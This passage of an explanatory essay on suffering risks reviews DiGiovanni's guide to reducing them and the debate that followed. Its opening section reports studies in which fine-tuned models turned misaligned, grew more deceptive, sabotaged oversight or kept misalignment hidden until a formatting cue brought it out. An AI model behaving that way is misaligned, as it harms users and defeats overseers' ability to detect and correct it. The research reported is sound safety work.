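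Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. This time the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers, so it couldn't have copied malice from examples written by another AI. In GPT-4o, they found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. It seems that GPT-4o had already learned to represent nasty characters, and that fine-tuning made it act more like one.

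The amount of misalignment depends on the model, the training and the questions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment when models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although those models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

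CLR researchers led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the trait they don't want, then remove it afterward. In a simple test, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

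Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misalignment from three kinds of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. The meaning of the instruction seems to matter, because some irrelevant instructions had no such effect, even one worded much like an instruction that worked.

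A model that passes the usual tests may still be misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary, helpful conversations. The models behaved well when asked the standard questions without special instructions, but often gave misaligned responses when told to format their answers as text in a Python program.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, no special instructions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
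|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Retraining can also hide misalignment. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out with code-related cues after 10,000 harmless examples. Similarly, after inoculation prompting, the instruction used in training could trigger misalignment, and so could instructions with the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker, but still present, when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

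These results are still very far from an s-risk. The models gave harmful answers, but there is no sign that they had a lasting goal of causing suffering, and even advice to commit an ordinary crime counted as misalignment. For an s-risk, a malicious character would have to survive later training and shape the stable goals of an immensely powerful AI. Those goals would also have to involve suffering, since a villain who wants only money or control might have little reason to cause it on a cosmic scale. The experiments do show that developers can make a model malicious by accident and fail to notice. CLR considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure, and in 2026 decided to narrow its experimental work to them.

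### Digital workers and simulated worlds

An s-risk could also arise without malice. DiGiovanni imagines an intergalactic civilization that forces astronomical numbers of digital minds to do its computing. He compares this to slavery, in which slaveholders mainly wanted labor and allowed immense suffering because they gave their victims little moral consideration. If an AI locked in similar values, the digital minds might never gain protection.

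This could happen only if digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. On some theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a computer running the right program could feel pain. On others, consciousness requires a living body or some other biological feature that ordinary computers lack, in which case no amount of computer labor would be an s-risk. Even if some programs could suffer, the ones that do most of the work might not be of that kind.

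DiGiovanni also thinks that an s-risk from digital labor is unlikely if it is very easy to design digital minds that don't suffer, but that some agents may not bother if it is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing suffering would reduce output by 5%. An owner willing to give up 10% of output to spare workers from suffering would accept this loss. But if the same owner thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the workers can suffer, they may be willing to give up only 2%, and any suffering would continue. Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer could therefore be dangerous even among people who care about suffering.

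Simulations raise a harder version of the problem. A civilization might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to predict how aliens would behave and avoid harmful encounters with them. A crude simulation would contain no one who could suffer, but a more detailed one could give better predictions and might also contain sentient beings. Generations of simulated animals might then endure hunger, disease and predation.

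The owner of a digital workforce could in principle redesign the workers so that they don't suffer but still do the same work. But removing suffering from a simulation of evolution might make its predictions less accurate. This pathway therefore requires that digital minds can suffer, that detailed simulations are much more useful than crude ones, and that those who run them value accuracy more than the welfare of the simulated beings.

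### Wild animals on Earth and beyond

Wild animals on Earth already suffer from hunger, disease and predation. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of the young die early. How much suffering this involves depends partly on which animals can feel pain.

Settlers who seeded other planets with life would multiply this suffering. If animals evolved there and nobody protected them, each planet might on average produce as much suffering as Earth's evolutionary history. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to spread biological life may be weak, since digital minds could be cheaper to create and more productive. But people who value untouched nature for its own sake would not accept digital minds as a substitute, and they might think more wild nature was worth the extra suffering.

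Animals may also exist on other planets already. DiGiovanni cites an estimate that billions of planets in the Milky Way could support life, and points out that the apparent absence of intelligent aliens doesn't rule out other sentient beings. But we have no evidence that such beings exist. Their suffering would count toward an s-risk only if life from Earth could reach and help them.

Future people might leave these animals to suffer for the same reasons that people mostly leave wild animals on Earth to suffer. They might not care, they might have other priorities, or they might fear making things worse. DiGiovanni expects the last reason to weaken as forecasting improves. If people now ignore this suffering partly because they feel powerless, they might also care more once they had the means to help. But vaccines and contraception could already help some wild animals on Earth, and people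 rarely use them for that purpose. Even a civilization that could safely relieve suffering on other planets might prefer to spend its resources on itself, or to leave nature alone.

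## Other remedies, the guide's reception and its author's later doubts

DiGiovanni discusses several remedies besides cooperation between AIs, including persuading future people to help wild animals. He sorts them into targeted approaches, which try to block one pathway to s-risks, and broad approaches, which try to change factors common to many pathways. The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew a similar distinction, according to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*.

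Both kinds of remedy must change something that people today can affect, and the change must last. A ban on forcing digital minds to work would fail the first requirement if economic pressure made such work inevitable, and the second if the next government repealed the ban.

A targeted approach changes only a few factors, so its side effects are easier to foresee. But it relies on particular assumptions about the future, and one overlooked fact can make it useless. A broad approach can help in futures nobody has imagined, but it changes so many things at once that some may get worse. DiGiovanni doesn't think our uncertainty clearly favors either approach.

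Other people's reactions matter too. Suppose one group spends $1 million lobbying against space settlement because it fears s-risks, and another spends $1 million lobbying for it. If the campaigns cancel out, both groups would have done better to compromise and spend the money elsewhere.

### Safer AI and safer laboratories

Alignment work is an obvious targeted remedy. An AI that nobody controls might run vast numbers of suffering computations to carry out its plans and might start conflicts more readily. Preventing this would also give people time to think about how to settle space. But DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. An AI with typical human values might spread sentient life without protecting it, and a cruel ruler could put an aligned AI to terrible use. Partial progress could also make a near miss more likely.

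MichaelStJules (2021) raised a further objection on the EA Forum, in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*. If an AI with no interest in minds wiped out humanity, the future might contain very little suffering. Safety work that prevented this would preserve a civilization that could cause an s-risk.

Another user, steve2152, who declared a conflict of interest, replied with an analogy to darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want. The rest of the board is AIs with goals close to human concerns, some of which would lead to terrible suffering. Off the board is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. He expects developers to hit the board anyway, because they all want AI to do what they intend and the obvious techniques will get them close. Better aim would then mostly move darts from elsewhere on the board to the bullseye.

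Whether safety work makes developers more likely to hit the dangerous part of the board, outside the bullseye, depends on how often they would otherwise miss the board completely. Suppose the chances are 20% for the bullseye, 40% for the rest of the board and 40% for a complete miss. If safety work changes them to 30%, 50% and 20%, the chance of hitting the dangerous part rises from 40% to 50%. But if developers would never miss the board, any improvement in aim would lower that chance. Today's models learn from human writing, and even the malicious characters they adopt are recognizably human, which gives steve2152's expectation some support. MichaelStJules was still not convinced that better aim would help, because an AI closer to human values might create more sentient beings and give its rivals more to threaten.

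DiGiovanni counts coordination between AI laboratories and better security within them among the more robust remedies. Laboratories racing to build the first general AI have little reason to spend time on improbable disasters, since precautions against them don't make a product more useful. Coordination could ease the competitive pressure. Stronger defenses against hackers and checks on the power of a laboratory's leaders would make it harder for a malevolent person to take control of an AI.

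These measures could also backfire, although DiGiovanni doesn't discuss how. If laboratories coordinated by merging their projects, fewer rivals would remain to restrain whoever ended up in charge. Good security would also protect that person.

### Values, politics and knowledge

An s-risk can happen only if the most powerful agents of the future don't care enough to prevent it. Promoting suffering-focused views, or arguing against the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, might therefore help against every type of s-risk. But campaigns for these views might provoke campaigns for opposing ones, or produce zealots who trust their own predictions too much and do whatever they believe will minimize suffering. DiGiovanni would rather promote careful reflection that people with other values could also welcome, for example by presenting neglected thought experiments.

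Moral circle expansion means widening people's concern to more kinds of beings, such as wild animals and digital minds. It could make future people less willing to exploit these beings or leave them in misery. But people who value such beings may want to create more of them. If concern for digital minds cut the share of miserable ones from 10% to 2%, but led people to create 1,000 minds instead of 100, the number of miserable minds would rise from 10 to 20. Wider concern could also make a near miss worse, because a flawed AI would have more kinds of beings to care about in the wrong way.

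In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) adds that controversial advocacy could cause a lasting backlash. He suggests promoting suffering-focused views as well, partly to counter the downsides of a wider moral circle.

Less polarized politics would make compromise easier. If a minority of voters cared strongly about digital minds and the majority was indifferent, a compromise could protect those minds without much burden on anyone else. International cooperation could slow races to build AI, and stable democracies might keep malevolent people out of power. Baumann lists voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting as possible ways to reduce polarization. He also proposes clearer rules for governing space and research on how laws against extortion could apply to new kinds of agents.

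DiGiovanni thinks political reform is particularly useful if lock-in isn't coming soon, so the shorter AI timelines of 2026 weaken the case for reform. Stability also has a drawback, because institutions that last will preserve whatever attitude to digital minds they started with, which may be indifference.

People who can't reduce s-risks directly can build knowledge for those who come later. Future people will know more about the dangers but have less time to prepare. DiGiovanni suggests writing about risk factors, studying fields such as history, economics and machine learning, and promoting cooperative norms. Baumann considers such capacity building perhaps the most important thing to do, and warns against measuring it by the number of converts. But the knowledge could be misused. For example, a detailed account of how threats succeed would help someone who wanted to make them.

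### How readers received the guide

The guide attracted little public discussion. A few people welcomed it on the EA Forum, and one asked for a fuller section on next steps, with reading lists, research topics and concrete opportunities. The original two-sentence section suggests donating to the Center on Long-Term Risk or the Center for Reducing Suffering, or asking them for career advice.

A later essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering adopts the guide's summary of incidental, agential and natural s-risks. The Center is a close ally, and the typology was Baumann's and had already appeared on the Center's website. The guide itself seems to have received hardly any substantive criticism, and the most serious challenge to its reasoning has come from DiGiovanni.

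### The argument from unawareness

In the guide, DiGiovanni treats our ignorance of the far future as a reason to look for remedies that would work even if we were wrong about a good deal. In a series of EA Forum posts in 2025, he argued that this ignorance goes too deep for us to say that any action is better than another for the world as a whole. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated the argument that June with three premises:

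1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that A has better total consequences.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, because of unawareness: we conceive of some possible outcomes only coarsely and of others not at all.

It follows that no impartial preference between actions is justified. "Impartial" here means giving weight to everyone an action affects, however distant they are in space or time.

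The first premise only requires us to expect, in some sense, that an idealized version of ourselves who could add up all the consequences would assign A the higher expected value. We can expect this without calculating the consequences ourselves. But it isn't enough that A follows a good rule of thumb, unless we can explain why the rule tracks total consequences.

A numerical example illustrates the second premise. Suppose we expect a remedy to prevent 5 units of suffering, and defensible estimates of the harm from its side effects range from 0 to 8. Its net benefit compared with doing nothing then ranges from −3 to +5. Each estimate is already an average over possible outcomes, and we have no good reason to give the estimates any particular weights. This differs from a bet with equal chances of winning 5 and losing 3, where the known chances give an average value of 1.

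DiGiovanni concludes that in such a case, nothing justifies calling the remedy better than inaction, worse, or exactly as good on impartial grounds. If the two were exactly as good, a small extra benefit would make the remedy better. But a guaranteed benefit of 1 would only move the range to between −2 and +6, which still includes zero.

DiGiovanni supports the third premise, the boldest, partly by pointing out how little we know about superintelligence, space settlement or other civilizations. He also cites cases in which people discovered that a seemingly good act might do harm. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum in July 2026, he gave the example of persuading people to eat less beef. This might harm more animals than it helps, because people may eat chicken instead, and it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat.

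One participant objected that people had known for many years about this problem and similar problems with AI safety advocacy, so they had misjudged a known risk rather than been unaware of it. DiGiovanni replied that they had probably understood the risks too coarsely to give them enough weight. That may be true, but it makes his evidence harder to test, because almost any misjudged risk could count as one that people understood too coarsely.

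### What it means for reducing s-risks

The new argument challenges both of the guide's answers to cluelessness. The first answer is to influence which persistent state the world enters, so that we don't have to predict everything that follows. DiGiovanni now argues that we picture these states too coarsely to compare them and can't control our influence on them precisely enough.

In his example, an intervention shifts 10% of the probability from a takeover by rogue AI to control by benevolent humans, but also shifts 1% from rogue AI to malevolent humans. Suppose each percentage point shifted to benevolent control prevents 1 unit of suffering, and each point shifted to malevolent control adds somewhere between 2 and 30 units. The net effect then lies between preventing 8 units and adding 20, so we could not tell whether the intervention helped even if we knew exactly how it changed the odds.

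The guide's other remedy is capacity building. Future people may well know more than we do, but we still must judge whether our attempts to help them will do more good than harm. Even saving money for later could backfire if others copied the idea and failed to fund something urgent.

None of this is a retraction of the guide. The argument applies to every action, including s-risk work, and DiGiovanni's main worked example concerns efforts to stop AIs from disempowering humans. He published his research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026, the year after the series. He has said that relieving suffering matters profoundly to him, but that once he counts effects on the far future, he has no particular reason to think he is relieving suffering overall. He also denies that the argument makes everything pointless, since honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us.

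### Replies from the 2026 competition

In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited critiques of the argument and offered up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive objection. People submitted 76 essays, and a selection appeared that August in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). In *Results*, Aldred (2026) reported that the judges gave three ordinary prizes and withheld the large one because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and the other two, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had also written about cluelessness, so this was not really an outside verdict.

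The simplest reply is to ignore the problem. tobycrisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* starts from the idea that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that we have other reasons for acting, such as compassion, and that the argument might be a reason to act on those instead.

Others say that the effects we can't foresee cancel out, leaving only the ones we can estimate. DiGiovanni responds that not knowing which way the unforeseen effects point is no evidence that they balance exactly. Learning of one new effect should also change what we expect of those still unknown, and it would be a coincidence if they still balanced.

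A forum user called Arepo defended ordinary best guesses, arguing that precise estimates work well in short-term decisions and that long-term decisions are not different in principle. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. He thinks we should suspend judgment when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that comparisons of total consequences currently always depend on such choices. But he also said in the *AMA* that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, and he advises including every estimate when it seems arbitrary to pick one. His third premise therefore rests on a judgment about how wide the ranges are, and a reader who finds narrower ranges defensible can reasonably reject the premise.

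The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of the prizewinners, accepted ranges of estimates and argued that they still justify some preferences. Suppose there are two remedies and two defensible ways to estimate their effects:

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy A | +5 | −3 |
| Remedy B | −3 | +5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tossing a coin between A and B | +1 | +1 |

The coin toss beats doing nothing on both estimates, although neither remedy does. If we may prefer an option that is better on every estimate, at least one impartial preference is justified, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong. Thornley then suggested choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one estimate. One judge called this very weak support, because the same action may look terrible on another estimate. The judge also doubted that we can tell in practice which actions qualify.

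Magnus Vinding, whose work on suffering-focused ethics the guide cites, won a prize for arguing that justification comes in degrees. Under DiGiovanni's rule, a single dissenting estimate can turn a clear preference into no preference. One of Vinding's alternatives divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The remedy with a range from −3 to +5 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 4. Doing nothing has a midpoint and half-width of 0, so the remedy gets a mildly favorable score of 0.25.

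A judge objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly vague. If the lower end were −6 instead of −3, the midpoint would be −0.5 and the score would fall to about −0.09. Vinding thinks his proposal favors research and saving flexible resources, which would strengthen the case for capacity building. But we can't use it to learn much about a remedy unless we can say roughly where the remedy's range ends.

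The third winning essay, by an author using the name Impartial Partially, defended a version of bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the consequences we aren't clueless about. In this version, we ask how an action affects each person, leave out the people for whom we can't tell, and add up the effects on the rest. A donation that protects children from malaria might then be justified even if we have no idea how it will affect the far future. One judge found the argument persuasive but doubted that this version would settle many real choices, since such a donation seems good for some future people and bad for others.

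Even if bracketing works, it may not help the guide's case. DiGiovanni thinks that someone who accepts bracketing should arguably prioritize near-term causes, because the people we can be confident of helping are mostly alive today or soon will be. The possible victims of an s-risk would be among those we set aside.
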